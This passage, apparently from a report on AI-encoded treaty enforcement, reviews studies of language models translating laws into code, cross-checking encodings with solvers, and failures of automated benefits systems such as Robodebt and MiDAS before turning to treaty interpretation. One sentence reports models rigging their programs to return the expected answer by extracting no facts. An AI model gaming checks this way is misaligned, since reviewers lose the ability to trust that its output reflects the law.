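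The models also had trouble linking one passage to another. One rule lets a company close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a statement for "has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)", but nothing in their encoding of that clause could make the statement true, so the permission never applied. In a treaty, the same fault would disable an exemption, and the inspector would report a violation by any party that relied on it.

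Researchers can also check an encoding against test cases. Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, had a model turn data-breach laws from 13 American states into Python, and the code passed 89.4% of their tests. These tests checked whether the code captured features such as conditions and exceptions, but not whether it reached the right result in a case.

In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn American tax forms into code, with a separate function for each box on a form. Whenever a box came out wrong on a set of sample returns, the model rewrote the function for that box. The researchers then ran the finished programs on other returns, which accountants had written independently. GPT-6's programs got every return right for both 2024 and 2025. Before any repairs, they got 95% right for 2025. When GPT-6 worked out the 2025 returns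 without writing a program, it got 38% right, or 66% with web search.

Machine encoding works for these forms, but the tax authority had already done most of the interpretation by reducing the statute to numbered boxes with instructions for ordinary taxpayers, and accountants could supply returns with known answers. A new treaty has no such forms and no cases with known answers. The tests also exercised only about 73% of the possible paths through the programs, so they could miss an error in a rule for an unusual taxpayer.

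Human-written code can also be wrong. Han and colleagues compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with human-written ones and proved that 43 pairs were equivalent. The model had made a mistake in six of the other seven pairs. In the seventh, the human version was wrong because it used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

### Code that looks right

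A reviewer who can't run thousands of cases may instead check whether a machine-made encoding resembles an expert's. Graus tested how reliable this check is, using 95 models behind the Dutch permit website. He gave GPT-5.1 the legal text, along with each model's questions and possible results, and had it write new versions. For 58 of the models, he could run the old and new versions on the same combinations of inputs, 13,080 in all. On average, the two versions gave the same result only 51 to 53% of the time.

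Results varied widely around the average. GPT-5.1 made five attempts at each model, and for 19 of the 58 models its best attempt matched the expert version in every case. However, an office with no expert version wouldn't know which attempt was best.

Comparing a generated model's structure with the expert's was a poor way to judge whether it would give the same results. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical structure, a generated model about wind-turbine noise scored 0.85 but gave the expert's result in only 30% of cases. Another, about alarm systems, scored 0.37 but gave the expert's result every time, because it differed only in leaving out steps that had no effect.

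Checking a draft's logic doesn't ensure that it states the law correctly. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one model encode articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, while four others scored each draft for realism, form, logic and legal accuracy. Drafts that averaged above 70 out of 100 went to human reviewers. Averaging is a weak filter, since a draft that scored 10 on legal accuracy and 95 on everything else would still pass. The reviewers found drafts that ran without errors but misstated the law.

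In one of their cases, a manufacturer hires a medical firm to check whether its machine operators are fit to work. An exception in the GDPR lets the medical firm process the workers' health data. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for the underlying records, including anxiety scores and medication. The exception covers only the health professionals' work, but the model encoded it as covering the whole programme, so its rules allowed the department to have the records. An encoding of an arms treaty could fail in the same way if it exempted a hospital's entire medical AI project, because it would then also clear an army unit that took over the hospital's model.

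In another case, the model made passing an identity check a condition of the right to a copy of one's data. The check is only a precaution before the company hands the data over, but under the model's rules a customer who hadn't yet passed it had no such right. Nguyen and colleagues trace most such failures to the model's choice of what to represent, not to faulty logic. They also found models rigging the program to give the expected answer. If that answer was "false", for instance, a model might extract no facts from the scenario, so that the program could only return "false".

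### Listing every disagreement

An expert's encoding takes time to write and may itself be wrong. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) instead compares machine-made encodings with each other. It illustrates the method with an invented rule that lets a company keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule lists two grounds for deletion, that the retention period has expired and that the person has asked for erasure, but leaves unclear whether one is enough or both must hold.

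Let *b* mean that there is a legal basis, *p* that the period has expired and *e* that the person has asked for erasure. One encoding treats either ground as enough, and the other requires both:

- Encoding A: the company may keep the data if *b* and not (*p* or *e*)
- Encoding B: the company may keep the data if *b* and not (*p* and *e*)

Without a legal basis, both encodings answer no. With one, they compare as follows.

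| Period expired | Erasure requested | A: may keep the data | B: may keep the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

The encodings disagree whenever there is a legal basis and exactly one ground applies. A person can see that in a table of four rows, but 20 conditions would need more than a million rows, so Vernie and Grabmair automate the search:

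1. A language model matches the conditions that mean the same thing in both encodings. If one encoding divides a condition more finely, for example by listing the ways to request erasure, the comparison ignores the extra detail.
2. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, finds a set of facts on which the encodings give different answers.
3. The solver drops every fact that makes no difference, which leaves a minimal pattern such as "legal basis, period expired, no request".
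4. It sets aside all the cases that fit this pattern and searches again, until no disagreement remains.
5. A language model turns selected patterns into short stories for a lawyer to judge. In the example, a hospital holds a patient's records, the retention period ended last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure.

In one study, nine models from different companies each encoded ten provisions of EU law, giving 360 pairs of encodings of the same provision. In 56 pairs, the encodings had too little in common for a useful comparison. About half of the remaining 304 pairs were logically equivalent, meaning that both encodings gave the same answer in every case the solver could compare. The other pairs disagreed on between one and 58,283 patterns.

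The overlap between two encodings was almost unrelated to the number of disagreements between them, with a rank correlation of 0.09 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Even among the quarter of pairs with the most overlap, only 42% were equivalent. Two encodings can list the same conditions and still reach opposite verdicts if one uses "and" where the other uses "or".

The figure of one half is not a general rate of agreement, because each encoding appears in up to eight pairs, so one unusual encoding is counted many times. How often a model disagreed with the others also varied greatly between provisions. The results depend, too, on the matching in the first step. Vernie and Grabmair used Claude Opus 4.6 for this because it was the most consistent over repeated runs, but they had no way to measure whether its matches were correct.

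### A real dispute and a plain mistake

One of the stories concerns the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as facial geometry, to infer their race. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the story, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. The system isn't used to label or filter lawfully acquired data.

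Eight of the nine models had encoded the exception in a way that decided the case, and they split four to four, though a majority either way would have had no legal weight. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others treated police work as a separate exception, so the system was legal under their encodings. Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3 and two others also required lawfully acquired data, which made it banned. People disagree about this sentence too. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading.

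The other story is about a gym contract that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The manager made up the clause during the sign-up meeting, the customer had no chance to change it, and the gym can't prove that they negotiated it. EU rules on unfair terms protect consumers only from terms that the parties did not individually negotiate. Kimi K2.5's encoding counted a term as not negotiated only if the business had drafted it in advance *and* couldn't prove negotiation, so it left the improvised clause outside the rules. The encodings by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 required only one of these conditions. Vernie and Grabmair call Kimi's version an error, because the rule about proof is meant to protect consumers, not to add a condition for protection.

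But GLM-5.1, like Kimi, wrongly treated advance drafting as part of the definition of a term that nobody negotiated. The directive gives it only as a case that always counts. GLM-5.1 still reached the right answer by another route. Comparing the two encodings reveals Kimi's "and" but not the misreading they share.

### Comparison as a safeguard for treaties

Before signing a treaty, two governments could encode the draft separately and use a solver to list the cases where their encodings differ. Programmers could correct a difference caused by a slip like Kimi's, but if the cause was wording like the AI Act's exception, the negotiators would have to choose a reading, because the solver can't determine which one they should adopt.

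Some systems also remove the disagreement between encodings. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had one model encode each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. For 12 of the requirements, a solver found that the five versions were not all equivalent. In their illustration, a requirement sets a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, and the versions differ on whether exactly 33°C is allowed. The model then rewrote each of the 12 until all its versions agreed, and left the new wording for a user to review. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) also uses the differences between several encodings to steer models towards a single formula. Removing disagreement this way is useful to an engineer who can overrule the result. If a model rewrote a treaty clause until the encodings agreed, it would be settling a point between two states, and the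 agreement would show only that the new wording was clear.

Errors that the models share limit the safeguard more seriously. Suppose each model misreads 10% of clauses, and half of those misreadings come from a mistaken commentary that all the models learned from. The comparison then misses errors in at least 5% of clauses, however many models take part. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) develops another check, in which an encoding is translated back into ordinary language and encoded again, and a solver compares the two encodings. This can catch a condition lost on the way, but a model that turns "or" into "and" on the first pass will probably keep the "and" on the second. Heydari and Leowald call the distance between a law and its encoding the "specification gap". A verifier can prove that a result follows from the encoding, but not that the encoding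 matches the law. Including a team of human coders would help, since a person and a model are less likely than two models to make the same mistakes.

The models in Vernie and Grabmair's study also saw only the text of each article. A lawyer would have consulted the definitions elsewhere in the law, the official guidelines and any court rulings. Giving the models these sources too might have removed some of the disagreements. Negotiators who want to know what their text settles by itself may prefer to give the models only the text, at least at first.

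No negotiator could work through 58,283 patterns, so someone has to choose which ones to review. Vernie and Grabmair grouped the patterns by where the two encodings diverged and kept the simplest one from each group, up to 25 per provision, which left 148 stories for the ten provisions. When a provision had too many, they dropped the patterns with the most conditions first. That is reasonable for a lawyer studying consumer law, but a state might go to the trouble of arranging eight unusual conditions to exploit a loophole in an arms treaty.

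Each government could answer the selected stories before seeing the other's answers. A story they agree on becomes a test case with a known verdict, like the accountants' tax returns. If they disagree, they have found a dispute before it leads to an inspector's accusation. But the solver can vary only the conditions that both encodings contain. If both define development only as changes to a model's weights, no story will test whether other methods should count.

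## Automated enforcement built on wrong encodings

Agencies in Australia, Michigan, Colorado and Britain used software to apply social security rules to very large numbers of people. Nobody caught the encoding mistakes in advance, and the software produced results that the law's authors had not intended. Courts and official reviews later established what the law required and what the software had done, so these cases show how an encoding goes wrong and what it takes to correct one.

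### Robodebt

Australian law sets benefits such as unemployment payments according to what a person earns each fortnight. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover money from people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings in any year since 2010–11. Tax records showed income over a longer period, usually a year. The software spread this income evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the government issued a debt notice.

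In an invented, simplified version of the rules, the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses their job and draws benefits for the 13 fortnights from January to June.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
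| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | $550 | $125 |
| Benefit due over the 13 fortnights | $7,150 | $1,625 |
| Benefit paid | $7,150 | $7,150 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,525 |

The tax office's total of $26,000 and the agency's record of what it paid are both correct, so the whole debt comes from dividing that total by 26.

Averaging gives the right answer for some people. Someone who drew benefits all year and earned $400 and $600 in alternate fortnights would lose $125 and $225 of benefit in turn, the same total as the $175 a fortnight that averaging gives. It fails when people draw benefits for only part of the year, or when their earnings move in and out of the range where the 50-cent reduction applies. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal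 Commission on the scheme, adds that students were especially likely to be misjudged because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them.

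Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging while the scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the government kept using the method on everyone else. It stopped only after the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019.

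The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in July 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It had heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality. In the report's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called averaging "without other evidence" a "patently unreliable methodology". An average might have been a reasonable way to choose which files to check, but the government treated it on its own as proof of a debt.

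In November 2020 the government agreed to repay $751 million plus $112 million in interest. After the commission reported, the claimants appealed against that settlement. According to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), they believed further evidence showed it was not fair and reasonable. The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, for $475 million in compensation and up to $73.5 million in costs. Services Australia expects payments to people who chose an individual assessment to begin in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme started (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

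### MiDAS

Michigan could penalise people for unemployment benefit fraud only if it proved that they had intentionally misled the state or concealed information. The software it introduced in 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), could not assess intent.

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) describes how MiDAS worked. The system searched for differences between what employers and claimants had reported, and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire when it found one. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded intentional fraud. It also recorded intentional fraud if the claimant chose certain answers, even if they stated that any false information was unintentional. It then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and could take the money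 from tax refunds and wages.

The agency had also changed its questionnaire, which now offered answers that MiDAS could process easily and no longer warned people that the agency would treat silence as fraud. A consulting firm had advised the agency to offer fewer answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as that an overpayment had been a mistake. The firm had also wanted clearer wording and recommended that an examiner review each of the program's decisions.

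MiDAS sometimes used averages too. The agency found that one claimant, Khadija Cole, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, which suggests that it had divided a total evenly across the weeks. It charged her $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency, so her case shows how the agency arrived at its figures but doesn't establish her innocence.

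Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. An early review of more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The full review covered every case in which someone was penalized and did not appeal, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

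| Who decided | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The agency may have sent investigators the stronger cases, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much the investigators improved the decisions. MiDAS had no test for intent, and in most of the reversed cases the agency had overpaid the person, but the person had not intended to commit fraud.

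In other cases the claimant owed nothing. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 and protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been entitled to all his benefits and declared its findings void.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, two months after the state's auditor general reported on the system. It then agreed to review past cases as part of a settlement in a federal lawsuit, and Michigan passed a law against fraud findings that rest only on mismatches found by a computer. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could seek damages for the breach of due process they alleged. In January 2024, more than ten years after the system began making these findings, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000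 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### Colorado's benefits system

Robodebt and MiDAS each applied one or two wrong conditions to a great many people, whereas the Colorado Benefits Management System, which went live in September 2004, contained more than 900 wrong rules. It determined who could receive food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers turned the conditions set by federal and state law into "decision tables", and a contractor built the software that applied the tables.

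Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), compiled the wrong rules from the programmers' own notes on their corrections. These are some of them.

| What the law provided | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Certain patients with breast or cervical cancer qualified for Medicaid whatever their income or assets | Refused them on the basis of income and assets |
| A drug conviction didn't bar people from food stamps unless a court found that they had misused the stamps | Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems |
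| Households could count phone bills as an expense | Ignored phone bills |
| Students generally had to work 20 hours a week to get food stamps | Gave food stamps to students who worked less |

The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

The state was slow to correct even the mistakes it knew about. The Denver Post reported the cancer rule in May 2005, and programmers fixed it in March 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers entered false data to make the software produce correct results. Residents brought a class action, and the federal government demanded that Colorado repay more than $10 million in overpaid food stamps. According to Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), the state repaid $9.4 million in 2008. Colorado still uses the system. Colorado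 Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) calculates that the state had paid the current contractor at least $315 million since 2018 to maintain and update it.

Citron used the case to argue that programmers were making policy. An American agency that wants to change a rule must normally publish a draft and consider public comments, while a person who disputes a single decision can ask for a hearing. A programmer who adds an income limit to a Medicaid rule in effect makes a new rule for everyone, but nobody has published or debated it, and the people it affects see only a refusal. Colorado's software kept no record of the rule and facts behind each decision, so a person at a hearing could not easily tell whether the agency had the facts or the rule wrong.

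She suggests several reasons for the changes. Programmers often know little about welfare policy, and they prefer yes-or-no questions. Federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions, so a programmer may be tempted to encode the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) adds that programmers embedded wrong rules mostly through mistakes or inattention.

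Her argument fits Colorado better than Michigan or Australia. In Michigan, a contractor wrote the code, but the agency supplied the decision rules. In Australia, a government department proposed Robodebt, and ministers put it into the budget. In both cases, officials with full authority approved those conditions. Rival states could make the same mistake if their negotiators approved an encoding because it used records they already had.

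### Two paydays in one month

The software for Britain's Universal Credit applied the regulation correctly, but a court still found the result irrational. Universal Credit is a monthly benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. Regulation 54 bases each payment on "the actual amounts received" in a one-month assessment period, which starts on the day of the month when the person first claimed. Claimants with children can earn a certain amount, called a work allowance, before the benefit falls by 63p for every further pound. The software added up the earnings that employers reported to the tax authority within each period.

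Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, received her pay on the last working day of each month. Her assessment period ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. When a month ended on a weekend, her pay arrived early, so the software counted two months' pay in one period and none in another. The table uses her monthly pay of £472 and the £192 allowance that applied at the time.

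| | One payment in each period | Both payments in one period |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings counted | £472, then £472 | £944, then £0 |
| Allowance used | £192, then £192 | £192, then none |
| Benefit deducted over two periods | £176.40 + £176.40 = £352.80 | £473.76 |

Johnson lost £120.96 each time, which is 63% of one allowance. In 2018 someone with her dates had four periods with no pay, so the loss was about £484 for the year. Johnson told the court she was losing about £500. Her benefit payments also swung from month to month. Another claimant, Claire Woods, received as little as £64 in one month and more than £1,000 in others. She hesitated to accept a promotion because two payments at the higher salary in one period would have cancelled her benefit for that period. The court heard that the problem might affect 85,000 claimants.

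The government admitted the effect was arbitrary but argued that the system needed simple rules a computer could apply. It had spent £1.3 billion on the software by 2018. One official said changing the calculation would cost many hundreds of millions of pounds or more, while another gave a minimum of about £7.35 million. Staff could instead correct each case by hand in about an hour and a half. Doing this once for all 85,000 claimants would take 127,500 hours, or a year's work for fewer than 80 people, though some claimants would need another correction when they changed jobs.

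In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal found the refusal to fix the problem so irrational that it was unlawful, a test claimants rarely meet. The court noted that the dates of weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead, and that the government had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". It also found no evidence that anyone had told ministers about the problem during the system's design.

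Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, traces the problem to the design of the computer system, but the Court of Appeal found that the regulation itself required the calculation. A lower court had read "based on" as letting officials adjust for early pay. The appeal judges rejected this reading, partly because Parliament had intended a computer to do the work without an official's judgement. A state could similarly argue that a vague treaty term must have whichever meaning the agreed software can apply.

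Johnson and Woods began their cases in April 2018, and two more claimants joined that summer. The new rule took effect in November 2020. It allows officials to move one of the payments to a different period, but Osborne reports in *UC and 'double payment' of wages* that staff had to do this by hand and relied largely on claimants to warn them. When asked in December 2020 about compensation for past losses, a minister replied that the remedy would apply "in future" (UK Parliament, *Parliamentary Written Question*, 2020). In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, an Upper Tribunal judge later declared four of one claimant's 2020 awards unlawful and ordered the government to decide them again.

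### Four kinds of encoding failure

The cases suggest a classification that also applies to treaties. The last column again uses the invented clause against developing AI systems "intended for offensive cyber operations".

| Failure | What goes wrong | Clearest case | Possible version in a data-centre treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient proxy | The software uses a figure that the agency already has in place of the fact that the law asks about | Robodebt | An inspector divides a laboratory's yearly computing total equally among its projects |
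| Dropped mental element | The software tests for the conduct but not for the intent that makes it a violation | MiDAS | An inspector reports every project that uses attack code |
| Silent change of rule | A programmer adds, alters or omits a condition, and nobody with authority notices | Colorado | The program leaves out an exemption for safety tests |
| Code too costly to correct | Officials know that the result is wrong but keep it because a change is expensive | Universal Credit | Both states accept that a definition is out of date, but approving new software would take a year |

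Each failure calls for a different check. A few invented cases with irregular incomes would have quickly exposed the flaw in Robodebt's proxy. A reviewer can check for a dropped mental element by looking for the line of code that tests for intent. Silent changes are harder to find because someone has to compare every rule with the text, including exceptions missing from the code. Negotiators can agree in advance who pays for corrections and how quickly they must be made.

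An AI inspector would probably be harder to correct than a benefits system of similar size, because both sides would have to approve each new version, and either might suspect that the other's request for a small correction was an attempt to create a loophole.

### Human officials also make mistakes

Defenders of automation can fairly point out that officials also make many mistakes. Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that reached them in the year to September 2016. Citron notes that low-level officials make their own policy when the official rules are unclear. On this view, software should be compared with the staff it replaces, and it has the advantage of treating similar cases alike.

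Colorado's food stamp error rate more than doubled when the new software arrived, which is some reason for caution, but it shows only that Colorado's software was bad. A better reason is that software mistakes follow a different pattern from human ones, even if they are no more common.

Suppose 100 officials each decide 100 similar cases, and each official has a 5% chance of misreading the rule. About 500 of the 10,000 decisions will probably be wrong. If a single program has the same 5% chance of containing the misreading, the expected number is still 500, but the actual number will be either none or all 10,000. With the officials, there is a 99% chance that at least one misreads the rule and at least one doesn't. People in the same position then get different answers, and someone is likely to complain. When a program gives everyone the same wrong answer, they have no different answer to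 compare it with. Woods could see that something was odd partly because her sister, whose assessment period began mid-month, didn't have the problem.

Officials share training and manuals, so they are less independent than in this example. Michigan's staff sometimes made fraud findings themselves, but they used the same decision rules as MiDAS and reached the same results. Adding a person to an automated process therefore helps only if that person is allowed to question the rule.

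Scale also affects whether challenging a program seems worthwhile. American courts weigh the cost of extra safeguards against their benefit when deciding how thorough a hearing must be. Paying an expert $100,000 to examine the software looks wasteful if the claimant is owed $2,000, but the same finding might help 10,000 other people who are owed $20 million in total. Citron argues that the usual comparison of costs and benefits is badly suited to such cases.

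Uniformity makes a mistake easier to fix once someone has found it. Programmers can correct every future decision with one change, and the agency can find the past decisions that the rule affected, as Michigan did. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) argues for basic quality controls that look for systematic errors, because fair hearings alone don't make decisions accurate. Such checks are easier when people can read the rules. Citron could count Colorado's errors because programmers had recorded each correction. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, reports that one state agency has since claimed that its AI system "taught itself" the eligibility rules, which would leave no rule tables to inspect.

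A treaty inspector might produce only a handful of findings in a decade, far too few for a review like Michigan's to reveal a pattern. Most of the kinds of people who forced corrections in these cases would also be missing. Benefit claimants knew their own earnings and could take that evidence to a lawyer, a newspaper or a court. A wrongly accused state could protest, but it might have to reveal secrets to prove its case. No state would have reason to object to being wrongly cleared, just as Colorado's students had little reason to report that they were receiving food stamps by mistake. To find wrongful clearances, the parties could regularly test the inspector on invented records of violations, with verdicts agreed beforehand.

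## How treaties are interpreted and why parties dispute them

Courts eventually told the agencies behind the failed benefits systems what the law required, but two states that disagree about a treaty often have no court that both accept, so each interprets the text for itself. They share a method of interpretation, set out in Articles 31 to 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*. The United States never ratified the convention but treats much of it as customary law. Even an inspector who claims only to apply a treaty has to interpret it, because, as Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012) point out in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, anyone who applies a rule must already have some understanding of its scope.

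### The Vienna rules

Under Article 31, interpreters read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Context" here means only the rest of the treaty (including its preamble and annexes), any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded it, and any document from one party that the others accepted as related to the treaty.

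*Constitutional Bait and Switch* (Koplow, 1989) describes a dispute over a term the parties never agreed to define. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted "heavy" missiles without agreeing on what "heavy" meant, so the American delegation published its own definition. The Soviet Union rejected it, then deployed the SS-19, which was bigger than any existing light missile but smaller than the heavy ones. The United States eventually conceded that the deployment was not a violation, although an inspector using the American definition would have reported one.

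Interpreters also take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that shows such agreement, and other international law that binds them. Every party has to agree, so the whaling resolutions that Japan had not supported didn't count. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one.

Article 32 gives negotiating history a secondary role. Interpreters may use it to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning if the other steps leave it ambiguous or obscure, or lead to an absurd result. Under Article 33, interpreters presume that the different language versions of a treaty mean the same thing. If a difference remains, they choose the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's purpose.

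The table applies these steps to the data-centre clause. In this hypothetical case, a team has connected a finished model to attack tools without changing its weights, and the parties disagree about whether the team has "developed" an AI system. All the evidence in the table is invented for the example.

| Step | Evidence | Reading of "develop" it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | The state switched to this method a week after signing | Broad |
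| Ordinary meaning | Engineers commonly call this work "developing" a system | Broad |
| Context | An annex on reporting mentions only training runs | Narrow |
| Object and purpose | The preamble gives the aim as preventing cyberattacks | Broad |
| Later agreement and practice | For three years both states reported only training runs, and neither objected | Narrow |
| Other relevant law | An older treaty between them defines "develop" to include assembly | Broad |
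| Special meaning | One delegation's glossary defined "develop" as training | Narrow, if the other side shared the definition |
| Negotiating history | A delegation proposed adding "or assemble", then withdrew the words | Narrow, unless it withdrew them as unnecessary |
| Other language version | Its verb means "create" | Broad |

Five steps favour the broad reading and four the narrow one, but the convention doesn't decide by majority. The International Law Commission, which drafted the rules, wrote that all the elements would be thrown into a "crucible" and their interaction would produce the answer. A programmer who wanted a score would have to invent the weights. With equal weights, the broad reading wins by one. If later practice counts double, the readings tie, and if special meaning also counts double, the narrow reading wins.

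An inspector that has only the treaty and a general knowledge of language would see four of the nine rows: ordinary meaning, context, purpose and the other language version. Three of those four favour the broad reading, so the inspector would probably be more confident than a lawyer who had seen all nine. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having AI agents apply the Vienna rules or, alternatively, writing special rules of interpretation into each treaty.

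### Lasers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty). It barred either side from defending its whole territory against missiles, so that each remained exposed to retaliation if it attacked first. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the testing and development of such weapons. No earlier official American statement had directly supported that reading.

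The dispute was about how three provisions fit together:

- **Article II** defines an ABM system by its function, as one for countering strategic (long-range) missiles, or parts of them, in flight, and adds that such systems are "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- **Article V** commits each side "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.
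- **Agreed Statement D**, in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) accompanying the treaty, covers future systems "based on other physical principles", which would include lasers. If such systems "are created in the future", the parties will discuss and agree specific limits on them. Its stated aim is to ensure that neither side deploys anything beyond what Article III allows, which is a small number of missiles, launchers and radars at fixed sites on land.

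The traditional reading is that the missiles, launchers and radars listed in Article II are examples, so Article V also covers lasers. The Reagan administration read the list as complete and concluded that only Statement D governs lasers.

| Weapon | Traditional reading | Reagan administration's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laser at a fixed test site on land | May test, but not deploy without agreement | May test, but not deploy without agreement |
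| Laser in space | May neither test nor deploy | May test, but not deploy without agreement |
| Interceptor missile in space | May neither test nor deploy | May neither test nor deploy |

Written as code, the readings differ by one condition:

- Traditional: *x* is an ABM system if *x* counters strategic missiles in flight
- New: *x* is an ABM system if *x* counters strategic missiles in flight **and** *x* consists of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars

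Senator Mitch McConnell entered findings by Republican committee staff supporting the new reading into the Congressional Record. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (McConnell, 1987), the staff argued that Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered lasers, because Article III would already have banned their deployment. They also noted that Article V prohibits machinery for reloading launchers rapidly but doesn't mention lasers, which can fire continuously. They thought this suggested that the article's drafters had only missiles in mind.

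Defenders of the traditional reading answered that "currently" would be a strange word to put before a complete list. Statement D calls future devices "ABM systems" and "components", the same terms Article V uses. It could also provide for lasers being "created" without contradicting Article V, because the treaty allowed both sides to develop and test them at fixed sites on land. Statement D was not superfluous either, because it counted a new device as a component if it was "capable of substituting for" a missile, launcher or radar, but not if it merely assisted one.

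The equally authentic Russian text uses the same verb, meaning "to create", where the English has "develop" in Article V and "created" in Statement D. Statement D therefore anticipates the same activity that Article V forbids in space. Either Statement D is an exception to Article V, as the Reagan administration needed it to be, or it concerns only lasers on land.

The traditional reading fits the text better. It gives "currently" an obvious function and doesn't need a supplementary statement about fixed sites to override an article with no exceptions. It also fits the treaty's purpose better, since unlimited testing in space would have brought each side close to the nationwide defence it had agreed not to build. But Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, wrote the day after McFarlane's broadcast that the legal issue was "ambiguous".

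In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, Nitze also warned that reading single sentences in isolation could hurt the United States. Washington was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union relied on another agreed statement, which exempted large radars built "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space", with no further condition. The American accusation required reading that exemption in light of the whole treaty, a method the administration was resisting in the dispute over lasers. An inspector that applied either method consistently would have rejected the American position in one of the two disputes. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

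### The secret record and the parties' practice

The administration relied heavily on the classified negotiating record, which consisted mostly of American cables, instructions and notes of conversations rather than a joint transcript.

According to these notes, in September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed that Article V's wording covered "any type of present or future components". That December an American negotiator, Raymond Garthoff, proposed the words "currently consisting of" because both sides recognised that there could be future systems. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, replied that Karpov might have meant only better versions of existing missiles and radars. The Republican staff added that Soviet negotiators had accepted "currently" only after Garthoff assured them that the treaty would deal elsewhere with limits on future systems.

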